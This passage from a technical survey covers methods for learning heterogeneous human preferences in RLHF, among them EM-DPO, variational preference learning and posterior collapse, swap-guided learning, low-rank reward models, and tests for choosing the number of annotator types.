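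For linked comparisons, EM is easy to initialize from an estimated outcome vector because the first E-step needs only choice probabilities. The estimated probability that type $k$ chooses the first response on pair $\ell$ is $(1+P_{k\ell})/2$. It's wise to keep these probabilities away from 0 and 1 so that a single surprising answer can't rule out a type completely. The resulting responsibilities can then weight the training data for any reward model, including a neural one that scores responses outside the original pairs. For example, an analyst could run the tensor method on a panel's answers to 100 shared pairs, then use the panel members' responsibilities to train on everything else they answered.

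Nguyen and Zhang tested starting points for rankings of 100 items, with types that differed on only five of them. Their spectral estimate was consistently closer to the truth than a random start or the moment estimate of Zhao and colleagues. No proof yet connects the spectral stage to the EM stage. The spectral theorem bounds the error of the starting point, but the size of the neighbourhood in which EM succeeds is unknown, so we can't tell whether that error is small enough.

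The K-means start in EM-DPO has a weaker justification. The K-means baseline described in the appendix represents each user by the average embedding of the texts they preferred, and the EM start presumably does the same. That average depends on which texts the user happened to see as well as on their choices. Averaging the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings would remove much of this noise and be closer to the moment calculations that have some theory behind them.

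### What is unproved for neural reward models

No convergence theorem covers EM when the reward model or policy is a large neural network. The likelihood is guaranteed never to fall only if each M-step raises the weighted log-likelihood over the whole dataset, and a short run of stochastic gradient descent doesn't ensure that. EM-DPO runs five EM iterations with a 7-billion-parameter model. Even an exact M-step would not guarantee that the algorithm ends near the true types. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM-DPO is sensitive to initialization and may converge to a saddle point, and they leave its convergence for language models to future work.

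Fruytier and colleagues offer some evidence that partial M-steps can work. They simulated two linear models in ten dimensions, starting near the true parameters. EM with a single gradient step per M-step needed more iterations than full EM but fewer than gradient descent on the likelihood. They also note that exact EM is mirror descent with a fixed step size, which rules out the usual deep learning practice of reducing the step size for smaller batches. The theory for small batches is still an open problem.

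The E-step already computes the probability of each annotator's answers, which is the denominator of that annotator's responsibilities. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is easy to monitor, and if it falls from one E-step to the next, the M-step between them failed.

Memorization is harder to detect because it makes the likelihood rise. A large model can memorize the answers of the annotators assigned to it. It then gives those answers a probability close to 1, so the next E-step assigns the same annotators to it with even higher probability, and the initial grouping becomes permanent whether or not it was right. Kwon and colleagues avoid such dependence between steps in their finite-sample analysis by using fresh data at every step, but few preference datasets are large enough for that. A precaution that needs less data is to split each annotator's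 answers in two, train on one half and compute responsibilities from the other, which requires at least two answers per annotator.

### Sixty simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their hard-assignment algorithm on annotators that GPT-4 simulated from prompts describing pairs of opposing preferences. Each training set mixed 30 annotators from each side of a pair, with another ten per side for testing. The algorithm trained two reward models based on the language model Tulu2-7B. On all three datasets, every annotator was in the correct group after the fourth iteration.

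This shows that alternating between assignment and training can work with language models, at least in an easy case. All members of a group followed the same written preference, so they differed from one another much less than real people do. The groups were also equal in size, which hides the effect of leaving out the groups' shares. Elsewhere in the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues vary the ratio of group sizes, and at ten to one a single reward model predicts the minority's choices with only 42% accuracy. They don't report whether the clustering still works at that ratio, where it would be most useful. They also don't compare hard with soft assignment.

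### EM-DPO on personalities and opinions

Chidambaram and colleagues ran harder tests, and the results were more mixed. They also trained models on K-means clusters of users and a single DPO model on all users together. The first table adds these models' accuracies to those given earlier for the simulated personalities, where each user made one choice. The average weights each type by its share.

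| Accuracy (%) | First opposed type (30%) | Second opposed type (30%) | Remaining type (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| EM-DPO, three-way | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| EM-DPO, binary | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| K-means, three-way | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| K-means, binary | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| Single model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 58.0 |

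With binary choices, EM-DPO did no better on average than the single model, as expected when the data can't separate the opposed types. It was less accurate than K-means on the first of those types. Three-way choices raised its average by 2.4 points, but among methods without true labels, the single model was still the most accurate on the remaining type, since a pooled model can fit mainly that type when the other two cancel each other out.

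The opinion test gave EM much more data per user, since each user answered 32 binary questions. The countries are listed with their shares of the users.

| Accuracy (%) | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 74.8 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| K-means | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
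| Single model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 73.9 |

EM-DPO was less accurate than the single model in Indonesia and Mexico, and average accuracy is almost the same for every method. The listed settings include 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy comes from that many, its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than nearly all of the differences between methods. In that case, results on this dataset are weak evidence of whether a method has found the right types.

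Chidambaram and colleagues put more emphasis on reward margins, the average difference in implied reward between the preferred and rejected responses. On this measure, EM-DPO beat even the models trained on true labels in all four countries (in Pakistan, 1.62 against 1.18). They suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries. But a margin also grows when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, which several rounds of training could cause. The accuracies give little support to the idea that EM-DPO found such structure.

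The scoring also favours methods with more models. For each group of users, it uses the collection's model with the largest margin on that group's evaluation data. According to the appendix, the K-means baseline has two clusters and EM-DPO has four types, a number chosen by tuning. With a single model, there is no choice. A fairer test would use a few of each new user's answers to choose a model, then score that model on the rest.

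## Variational preference learning and other continuous latent models

A developer who can't say how many types there are may prefer to do without them. Continuous latent models give each annotator a vector $z$ of a few real numbers, and one neural network computes $r(x,y,z)$, the reward of response $y$ for the kind of person that $z$ describes. The probability of an annotator's linked answers $V$ becomes

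$$\Pr(V)=\int p(z)\prod_{j=1}^{m}\Pr(\text{answer }j\mid z)\,dz .$$

The prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, describes how $z$ varies across the population. An integral over $z$ replaces the sum over $K$ types and is still outside the product.

Such a model can still represent discrete types, because the network's output can change in steps as $z$ varies. In the running example, $z$ can be a single number, with the network returning type 1's rewards when $z$ is negative and type 2's when it is positive. The prior puts half the annotators on each side. If the output changed smoothly with $z$, the model would instead represent annotators with a continuous range of trade-offs between accuracy and tone.

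### The evidence lower bound

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most influential model of this kind, variational preference learning (VPL). The integral over $z$ has no closed form, so VPL can't compute exact posterior probabilities as expectation-maximization does. Instead, it trains a second network, the encoder, that maps an annotator's labelled pairs to the mean and variance of a Gaussian $q(z\mid V)$, which approximates the posterior of $z$. The reward network is the decoder. In the language-model version, a frozen model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, an attention layer combines the annotator's pairs into $q$, and the decoder scores new responses from their embeddings and a draw of $z$.

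Both networks train on one objective. The inequality behind expectation-maximization, with $q$ in place of the responsibilities, gives

$$\log\Pr(V)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\sum_j\log\Pr(\text{answer }j\mid z)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid V)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The right side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term measures how well the decoder predicts the annotator's answers from $z$, and its second penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior. The two sides differ by the divergence of $q$ from the true posterior, so the bound is exact only if $q$ matches the posterior, which it usually can't. In the running example, the true posterior is two halves of a bell curve with unequal heights, which no Gaussian matches. Using one encoder for every annotator adds a second error. *VISTA* (2026), a method that infers people's values from a few survey answers, reduces this second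 error by adjusting each person's $z$ for 100 optimization steps with the decoder held fixed.

In the running example, suppose every annotator answers all six pairs. Using the exact posterior of $z$ raises the expected log-probability of an annotator's answers from −3.67 to −3.05, a gain of 0.61, but incurs a divergence penalty of 0.41. The net gain of 0.20 equals the amount by which linked answers depart from independence, so VPL learns from the same dependence that the moment methods measure. With one answer per annotator, the gain and the penalty are both 0.10, and the bound is the same whether the model uses $z$ or ignores it.

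Poddar and colleagues' printed objective differs only in bounding the log-probability of a single answer and subtracting the full divergence each time. In the running example, using $z$ would then add 0.10 per answer to the objective and subtract 0.41, so the model would do better to ignore $z$. No other use of $z$ could help, because this version bounds the pooled probability of each answer, which a single reward model already fits perfectly. A bound on all six answers together should subtract the divergence once per annotator, or with a weight $\lambda$ of 1/6 per answer. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, write the sum this way before adding their own weight.

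### Putting rewards on a common scale

Poddar and colleagues found that the decoder's rewards covered very different ranges for different values of $z$. They attribute this to training on comparisons, which they believe contain no information about scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, choice frequencies do determine the size of a reward difference. If annotators choose one response over another 90% of the time, its reward is 2.20 higher. But if annotators never err, the likelihood keeps rising as the differences grow, so the range for each $z$ depends on the details of training.

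Unequal ranges cause trouble when one policy trains on many values of $z$, since those with the largest rewards dominate the updates. The remedy replaces a response's reward with its average probability of beating other responses $y'$:

$$\tilde r(y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y,z)-r(y',z)\big)\big].$$

Every score now lies between 0 and 1. When each response in the running example is scored against the other six, type 1's scores are 0.98, 0.83 and 0.62 for $y_1$ to $y_3$ and 0.27 for each of the rest. Type 2's scores are 0.73 for each of $y_1$ to $y_4$ and 0.38, 0.17 and 0.02 for $y_5$ to $y_7$.

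The rescaling preserves the order of the responses but changes the spacing between their scores. Type 1's three equal steps of 2.20 become steps of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.35, and a different set of comparison responses would change them again. A policy that trades reward against divergence from the reference model would therefore behave differently under the new scores. In simulated navigation and object-moving tasks, the rescaling improved the trained policies.

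### Simulated users with conflicting tastes

Poddar and colleagues knew of no large preference dataset for language models with realistic disagreement, so they built their own. In Pets, two simulated users agree on the best and worst of four animals and disagree about the middle two. In the UltraFeedback versions, each user follows one of that dataset's rating criteria. The table gives accuracy with GPT-2. Distributional preference learning, an earlier method, predicts a distribution of rewards for each response but does not identify which users hold which view.

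| Accuracy (%) | Pets, conflicting pairs | UltraFeedback, two users | UltraFeedback, four users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 63.3 | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| VPL | 100.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

With Llama 2 7B, VPL reached 76.4% on the two-user data and the single model 47.2%, in one run each.

The two-user dataset keeps only pairs on which the users disagree, so their preferences are exact opposites and a single model scores near 50%. VPL's success there agrees with the theory, since linked binary answers can separate opposed types. The design also made inference easy, because the encoder read a few answers drawn from a fixed pool, of 100 examples for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama 2, and could learn what each answer implied. People's reactions to their own conversations would be a harder test, which Poddar and colleagues leave for later.

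VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped at test time. When half were flipped, the answers carried no information, and VPL matched the single model, as it should. The encoder's uncertainty also helps to choose questions. In the control experiments, asking the questions expected to reveal the most about $z$ gave the same performance with half as many queries.

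### What a good fit leaves undetermined

A model can predict preferences accurately without recovering $z$. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so if we apply the same rotation to every annotator's $z$ and have the decoder undo it, the likelihood stays the same. A coordinate of $z$ that seems to represent concern for tone in one training run may therefore be a blend of tone and accuracy in the next.

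The model may also fail to recover the population's distribution. A decoder that switches from type 1's rewards to type 2's at $z=0$ describes two equal groups, while one that switches at $z=0.25$ describes groups of 60% and 40%. If each annotator gives two answers, the second decoder, with the rewards of the earlier 60/40 population, has the same likelihood as the first. Even with more answers, training maximises a bound rather than the likelihood, and the bound favours decoders whose posteriors look Gaussian. This bias comes from the encoder, not from the annotators' preferences. A plot of the encoder's means doesn't show the distribution either, since annotators who answered few questions land near zero whatever their preferences.

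Maximizing the bound is a further problem. In the simplest decoder, the reward for a response is a shared part plus $a\,z$ times some feature. Flipping the signs of both $a$ and the encoder's output leaves the bound unchanged. Midway between these two solutions, $a$ is zero and the decoder ignores $z$, which gives a lower bound value. The bound is therefore not concave, and gradient training may stop at any stationary point. No published theorem seems to bound VPL's error in parameters, predictions or policy value.

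### How a model comes to ignore its latent variable

The worst outcome of training is posterior collapse, where the encoder returns the prior for everybody and the decoder behaves like a single reward model. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) proves that a fitted model's exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the probability it assigns to the data doesn't depend on $z$. This follows from Bayes' rule, because multiplying the prior by a constant and renormalizing returns the prior. This condition, latent variable non-identifiability, concerns one fitted decoder, so the model can collapse even when the population is identifiable from the data.

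Collapse sustains itself, as identical starting types do in expectation-maximization. While the decoder's output doesn't depend on $z$, changing the encoder can't improve the fit, so only the divergence term affects the encoder, moving it towards the prior. Once the encoder returns the prior, $z$ is pure noise, and using it can't improve the decoder's fit.

The gain from escaping collapse can be very small. In the running example it was 0.20 per annotator with six answers, but it is 0.02 with only two answers about the same quality. Koo and colleagues attribute collapse to having too little data per person, which lets the divergence term dominate. A large decoder adds to the risk because, if each training pair has one label from one annotator, it can memorize the labels and predict every answer without knowing who gave it.

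### Testing for collapse by swapping answers

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for collapse directly by comparing the log-probability the decoder gives an annotator's choices when $z$ comes from the encoder with the log-probability it gives them when $z$ is drawn at random from the prior. Under VPL, the difference stayed negligible throughout training, and the encoder's means and log-variances drifted to zero, the prior's values.

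A second experiment reversed all of an annotator's answers to simulate a person with the opposite preferences. On Pets, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the encoder's mean changed sign and its variance stayed the same. With an 8-billion-parameter model neither changed, so the encoder's output did not depend on which response the annotator had chosen.

Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), turns the healthy pattern into a training target. Let $\mu$ be the encoder's mean for an annotator and $\ell$ its log-variance, and let $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ be the values for the reversed answers. SPL adds the penalty

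$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big),$$

where $\eta$ balances the two parts. The first part is smallest when the means point in opposite directions, which an encoder that ignores the labels can't achieve. SPL also passes $z$ through a series of invertible transformations, so that the posterior need not be Gaussian. The part of the encoder's output that changes sign under a swap controls the shifts in these transformations, and the part that doesn't controls the scaling. Finally, the decoder uses $z$ to rescale and shift the response embedding, which lets the influence of $z$ vary from person to person.

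The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model with $\lambda=3\times10^{-6}$. An "active unit" is a coordinate of $z$ whose encoded mean varies noticeably across the evaluation data, so 0% indicates collapse.

| | Pets, accuracy | Two types, accuracy | Two types, active units | Four types, accuracy | Four types, active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 60.7% | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
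| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 100.0% | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

The two-type and four-type data come from UltraFeedback, but these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A single reward model scores 62.6% here but scored about 50% in the original VPL experiments, so the two versions of the dataset must differ.

The evidence for SPL is good on four types. VPL collapsed with both models at all three values of $\lambda$ that Kim and Kim tried, and SPL never did. On two types, VPL had 91% active units but was no more accurate than a single reward model. Its $z$ varied between annotators without helping to predict their choices, perhaps because it encoded the subject of the pairs they had seen. The percentage of active units can therefore reveal collapse but can't show that a model has learned anyone's preferences. Similarly, adding only the swap penalty to VPL,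 with the smaller model and four types, raised active units from 0% to 46% but accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.6%.

The causes of collapse are less clear than the remedy. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy feedback on complex text destabilizes the encoder, and that the decoder can do well without $z$ because it sees the full prompt and response. The second explanation requires something like memorization, since the text alone doesn't show which annotator is answering. They also name sparse data as a condition for collapse, but when they gave the smaller model only two to four pairs per annotator, VPL's active units on the four-type data rose from zero to 31%. Its accuracy still matched the single model's.

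A strong divergence penalty doesn't explain the collapse either, since on two types VPL collapsed at the weakest penalty weight, $3\times10^{-7}$, but not at ten times that value. Both weights are far below $1/n$ for any realistic number of answers $n$, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood, and the penalty for using $z$ is trivial next to any gain in fit. It seems more likely that training never starts using $z$.

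The swap penalty treats every annotator's mirror image as a plausible person. That suits two opposed types but doesn't fit preferences that nearly everyone shares, since the mirror image of someone who likes fluent text prefers gibberish. The two types in the running example aren't mirror images of each other either. Kim and Kim prove that the upper bound on how badly their transformations break the mirror symmetry is smaller than the bound for standard transformations. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the result doesn't address whether preferences can be recovered.

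Plots of $z$ can also suggest total collapse when $z$ still carries some information. Koo and colleagues train on data that stays on users' devices, with half the devices holding comparisons about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They diagnose collapse in VPL because plots of $z$ for the two groups overlap. But with ten devices and the Qwen 2 model, VPL won 62% of helpfulness comparisons against a frozen baseline, while the two methods without personalization won 48% and 49%. This is hard to reconcile with total collapse. Their version of VPL is also unusual because the amounts $z$ adds to the scores for "A" and "B" don't depend on the responses, so a fixed $z$ could express a habit of choosing A but not a preference for helpfulness.

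A more informative test is to give the decoder another person's $z$ and see whether its predictions get worse. *VISTA*, which adopts the swap penalty, selects models by this kind of contrast. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) scores each user's held-out pairs with two reward directions, one fitted to that user and one fitted to a randomly chosen other user.

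### Numerical breakdowns in robot tasks

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, use "posterior collapse" for a different failure. When they trained VPL on simulated robots, the encoder began to return NaN, the "not a number" value that software produces when a calculation overflows or divides zero by zero. This happened in a humanoid task with 25 and with 5 comparisons per annotator in the encoder's input, and in a kitchen task with 30.

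In posterior collapse, strictly defined, the encoder returns valid numbers, a mean of zero and a variance of one for every user, and training continues smoothly. An encoder that returns NaN has no posterior to compare with the prior. The usual fixes for NaN are smaller gradient steps and limits on extreme values, neither of which would make a decoder use $z$. Kalra and colleagues found that encoding fewer comparisons at a time often made training stable.

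Their accuracy tables are better evidence of collapse than the NaN values. In the simplest kitchen task, one user wants the robot to open the microwave and the other wants it to move the kettle. Over five runs, VPL's accuracy averaged 63% for the first user and 38% for the second, with standard deviations of about 39 points, but the average over both users was 50.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.8. Whenever the model got one user right, it got the other wrong, as a model does when it ignores which user is asking. A single reward model averaged exactly 50%.

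Kalra and colleagues' method reached 90.4% on this task without annotator identifiers in training. It computes the principal components of the differences between preferred and rejected trajectories, treats them as a basis of possible rewards, and weights them using a new user's answers. This doesn't contradict the negative results about anonymous comparisons, because the method infers a person's preferences from that person's own linked answers, between 15 and 250 of them depending on the task. The basis mostly reflects how the trajectories vary. The outer product of a difference is the same whichever trajectory wins, so the labels can affect the components only through the average difference.

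### Low-rank rewards with guarantees

Some continuous models come with theorems because they restrict how a person's vector enters the reward. *LoRe* (2025), for example, learns a shared set of basis rewards and models each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of them, so a new user needs only new weights. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) similarly uses a low-rank matrix to project the original features into a low-dimensional subspace.

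If each of $N$ annotators has separate weights on $d$ linear features, there are $Nd$ unknown weights. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let the annotators share a $k$-dimensional representation, which reduces the corresponding term in their bound to about $dk+Nk$. With 4,096 features, 1,000 annotators and $k=8$, that is about 41 unknowns per annotator instead of 4,096.

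*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* extends the idea to nonlinear reward models. Each annotator $i$ has a parameter matrix $\Theta_i=\Theta^{\text{init}}_i+BW_i$, where the $d_1\times k$ matrix $B$ is shared by all annotators and the $k\times d_2$ matrix $W_i$ is specific to annotator $i$. The theorems assume that every answer carries an annotator identifier, that the reward varies smoothly with its parameters, and that the algorithm finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. This last assumption avoids the difficulty that makes VPL hard to analyse.

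One theorem bounds the angle between the estimated and the best $k$-dimensional subspace. This is an error in parameters, though only in the subspace, because a rotation of $B$ cancels against the opposite rotation of the $W_i$ just as it does for $z$. The other theorem concerns policy value. The algorithm trains a policy for each annotator against the least favourable reward within a set distance of the estimate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the value that annotator $i$ loses relative to a target policy, such as the best one for that annotator, is at most

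$$\sqrt{\frac{k(d_1+Nd_2)}{Nm\,\nu}+\frac{k\,d_2}{m}+\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}}+b_i}\;.$$

Here $\nu$ measures how much annotators vary along the weakest of the $k$ shared directions, $T$ is their total variation outside those directions, and $b_i$ is the part of annotator $i$'s parameters that the low-rank model misses. If everyone's reward fits the model exactly, $T$ and $b_i$ are zero and the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many answers. In the paper's remark on sample complexity, the number of answers grows only as one over the permitted loss, which doesn't follow from the square root in the theorem.

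Adding annotators shrinks only the part of the first term that contains $d_1$. The rest of the bound depends on $m$, the number of answers from each person. With $k=8$ and a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ parameter matrix, $kd_2$ is 32,768, which is more questions than anyone will answer. With one weight per basis reward, $d_2$ is 1 and $kd_2$ is 8. The bound is also weaker for minority preferences. If a shared direction matters to only 1% of annotators, $\nu$ is about a hundredth of what it would be if everyone cared as much, which makes the first term about a hundred times larger.

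On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the method correctly predicted 74.7% of choices with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier algorithm.

### Adapting to a person in context

A transformer can also adapt to a new person without changing its parameters if its input includes that person's answers as examples. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) analyse a model simple enough for proofs. Rewards are linear in known features, $r_i=\theta_i\cdot\phi$, and the transformer has one layer of linear attention. It estimates $\theta_i$ by averaging $Y\Delta$ over the person's examples, where $Y=\pm1$ is the answer and $\Delta$ is the feature difference, and multiplying the result by a trained matrix.

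They prove that for some populations the predicted choice probabilities stay wrong for some people, even with unlimited examples and perfect training. The average of $Y\Delta$ is a nonlinear function of $\theta_i$, and no single matrix can recover $\theta_i$ from it for everyone. For example, suppose there is one feature and its difference is always $\pm1$. The average is then $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for a person with $\theta=1$ and 0.96 for one with $\theta=4$. A multiplier that gives the correct $\theta$ for the first person gives 2.1 for the second, so the predicted choice probability is 0.89 instead of 0.98.

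Sun, Xu and Wei describe this as a fundamental limit of binary answers that holds "even with expressive transformer architectures", but the theorem covers only the single linear layer. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the same person's answers would recover $\theta$ as the number of examples grows, if the features vary enough.

Their solution is to record how long people take to answer. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. People therefore decide faster when they care more, and the reward difference equals half the average answer divided by the average response time. That ratio is linear in $\theta$, so one matrix works for everybody. Suppose the model trains on $a$ examples per type, sees $b$ examples from a new type, and averages each answer and response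 time over $c$ annotators of the same type. The expected squared error of the prediction, which estimates twice the reward difference, is then at most of order

$$\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1{\sqrt{ac}} .$$

This bounds the prediction error for a new type, which may be unlike any in training. It also assumes that the annotators are already sorted by type, because the $c$ people who answer each question must be known to share one. If $c$ is large enough, response times would be unnecessary in theory, because the group's choice frequencies already determine the reward differences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* uses the same fact to learn about the size of a utility difference from one user's repeated comparisons on one task.

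In simulations with types unlike those in training, response times raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model from 69.4% to 87.5%, although accuracy on familiar types fell from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun, Xu and Wei also used records of 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, where each pair was a gamble on which item they would receive. With 16 examples from participants held out of training, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. Response times for long chatbot answers would be harder to interpret, since people spend much of that time reading.

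## Choosing the number of types and testing a fitted model

A tensor method or EM fitted with $K = 3$ will return three types whether or not the population contains them. The analyst therefore has to choose $K$ and then test whether the fitted types are real. The checks below are ordered from least to most laborious, and all of them require linked answers.

### Count the directions of disagreement

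The eigenvalues of the answers' covariance matrix give a first lower bound on the number of types, because $K$ types can differ along at most $K-1$ directions. In the running example, one eigenvalue (1.64) stands out from the other five (all 0.68), so there are at least two types. The singular values of $M_2$ are harder to interpret because shared preferences inflate the largest one.

With real data the noise eigenvalues are unequal too, so the analyst needs to know how large one can get by chance. To estimate this, the analyst can shuffle the recorded answers to each pair among the annotators who answered it. This preserves every win frequency and the record of who answered which pairs, and removes only the links between an annotator's answers to different pairs. With 600 annotators and six answers each, the largest eigenvalue after shuffling would usually be just under 1 and rarely above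 1.05, so an eigenvalue of 1.64 is clearly not due to chance.

The count is only a lower limit on the number of types. Three types with outcome vectors $P$, $0$ and $-P$ produce a single direction, and so does a continuous range of opinion between $P$ and $-P$. Annotators who habitually click the response on the left can also produce a direction if everyone sees the responses in the same order.

### Score held-out annotators on all their answers together

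The next step is to fit models with $K=1,2,3$ and so on to most of the annotators, and compute the log-probability that each model assigns to the complete answer sets of the rest. The table lists the results for four models of the running example, with unlimited data for fitting. The "wrong types" model has two equal groups that pick the first response with probability 0.8 and 0.6 on every pair, regardless of accuracy or tone.

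| Model | First response wins, every pair | Log-probability of one answer | Log-probability of six linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 0.70 | −0.611 | −3.665 |
| True types | 0.70 | −0.611 | −3.460 |
| Wrong types | 0.70 | −0.611 | −3.703 |
| The 60/40 population | 0.70 | −0.611 | −3.469 |

All four models fit the pooled data perfectly. Scoring held-out answers one at a time can't distinguish them, because each model's probability for a new person's single answer is the pooled frequency. On the linked score, the true types rank first and the wrong types last, below even the single model. Software that splits a dataset row by row and scores each row without the annotator's other answers therefore can't distinguish these models.

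Accuracy, the usual score for reward models, also fails to reveal the types here. The pooled model always predicts the first response and is right 70% of the time. Someone who knew every annotator's type would be right 90% of the time on the pairs that annotators of that type care about and 50% on the others, which also averages 70%. Accuracy ignores the difference between a confident prediction and a coin toss, which log-probabilities reflect.

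The true types gain 0.205 per annotator over the single model, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Detecting that gain at two standard errors would take about 45 held-out annotators, or about 400 if each gave only two answers. Distinguishing the true population from the 60/40 one takes nearly 1,000 annotators with six answers each, so a dataset can be large enough to determine the number of types but far too small to determine their shares.

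A sensible rule is to choose the smallest $K$ whose score is within one standard error of the best. That error should be computed across annotators, because answers from the same person aren't independent. The rule finds the number of types that predicts best with the available data. If real preferences are continuous, that number will keep rising as the dataset grows.

### Refit, match the labels and compare

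The likelihood of a Plackett-Luce mixture is in general non-convex, as Nguyen and Zhang note, so a single run of EM may miss the best solution. If one start in ten finds it, 29 starts are needed for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. It is best to compare values of $K$ using the highest-likelihood run for each, because a bad run at $K=3$ can make $K=2$ look right.

One can compare runs by matching their types by outcome vectors on the same set of pairs. This is safer than matching network weights, because weights can differ even when the predictions agree. The useful comparison is among the runs whose likelihoods are nearly tied for best. If these runs disagree after matching, the data don't determine the types. Fitting the model separately to two random halves of the annotators is a stricter version of this test.

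Agreement between runs shows that the algorithm is stable, but the types it finds may still be wrong. For example, hard assignment can repeatedly split annotators who answer at random into the same two spurious groups. Matching types between runs also inflates the measured agreement, because the best of $K!$ relabellings always produces some resemblance. Running the same comparison on shuffled data gives a useful baseline.

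### Plant types and try to find them

None of this shows whether a failure to find types means that there are none. To check, an analyst can keep the real table of who compared what, replace the answers with ones simulated from types chosen in advance, and run the whole procedure on them, including the choice of $K$. If the procedure can't find simulated types that are as far apart as the ones of interest, then failing to find types in the real answers isn't evidence that such types are absent. Simulating answers from a single type shows how often the procedure reports a second type when there is only one.

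The simulated annotators should be realistically noisy. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots, then rated and ranked them. The ratings and rankings had the same top choice in 68.8% of trials, and their average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.57, so the two orders agreed on about 79% of pairs. If each judgment were an independent, equally noisy reading of a stable preference, each would be right about 88% of the time, close to the 90% in the running example. But people gave the two judgments within minutes of each other and probably remembered the first, so the true noise is likely higher.

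*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports an experiment that comes close to a planted-type test on real comparisons. It took prompts from PRISM, a public dataset described below, and had GPT-4o choose between responses according to one cultural value at a time, such as traditional or self-expression values. Every label in a training set came from one known type, so the task was easier than with a mixture. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original responses, written by 21 different models, barely moved a language model towards the planted value, and the tuned model won close to half of its comparisons with the untuned one. When the candidate responses were deliberately generated to differ from one another, win rates rose to around 70–90%.

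The test measured what the tuned models wrote, so it doesn't directly show that the reward was unrecoverable. But it suggests a problem that no estimator can fix. If neither response in a pair expresses a given value, people who hold that value and people who reject it will answer alike and have the same outcome vectors.

Planted answers obey the model by construction. Success with them says nothing about whether real annotators do.

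### What an unnecessary type does to EM

Luo and Hashemi (2025), in *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression*, analyze what happens when EM fits one type too many. In their model, answers are numerical scores that are pure noise, unrelated to the features. EM fits two types with opposite weight vectors $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The correct value is $\theta=0$, where the two types coincide. They study how fast $\alpha$, the length of $\theta$ in units of the noise, shrinks to zero.

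If the estimated shares start equal, one step reduces a small $\alpha$ to about $\alpha-3\alpha^3$. This is a 3% reduction at $\alpha=0.1$ and a 0.03% reduction at $\alpha=0.01$, so going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 1,650 steps. If the shares start at 70% and 30%, each step reduces $\alpha$ by about 16%, and the same decrease takes about 13 steps. Equal shares are slower because the quadratic term of the log-likelihood cancels and leaves only a fourth power, which makes the likelihood almost flat around the truth.

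The flatness increases the amount of data needed as well as the time. With $n$ answers and $d$ features, the final error is of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ when the shares are nearly equal and $(d/n)^{1/2}$ when they are clearly unequal. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data for nearly equal shares, but only four times as much for clearly unequal ones. These rates come from a finite-sample theorem in which the shares are fixed at their starting values instead of being estimated.

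Even when EM updates the shares, it hardly changes them. With starting shares of 70/30 and $\alpha=0.1$, the approximate equations give final shares of about 69/31, although the data contain no groups. This suggests an easy check, which is to restart EM from several different shares and be suspicious of any type whose final share depends on its starting share.

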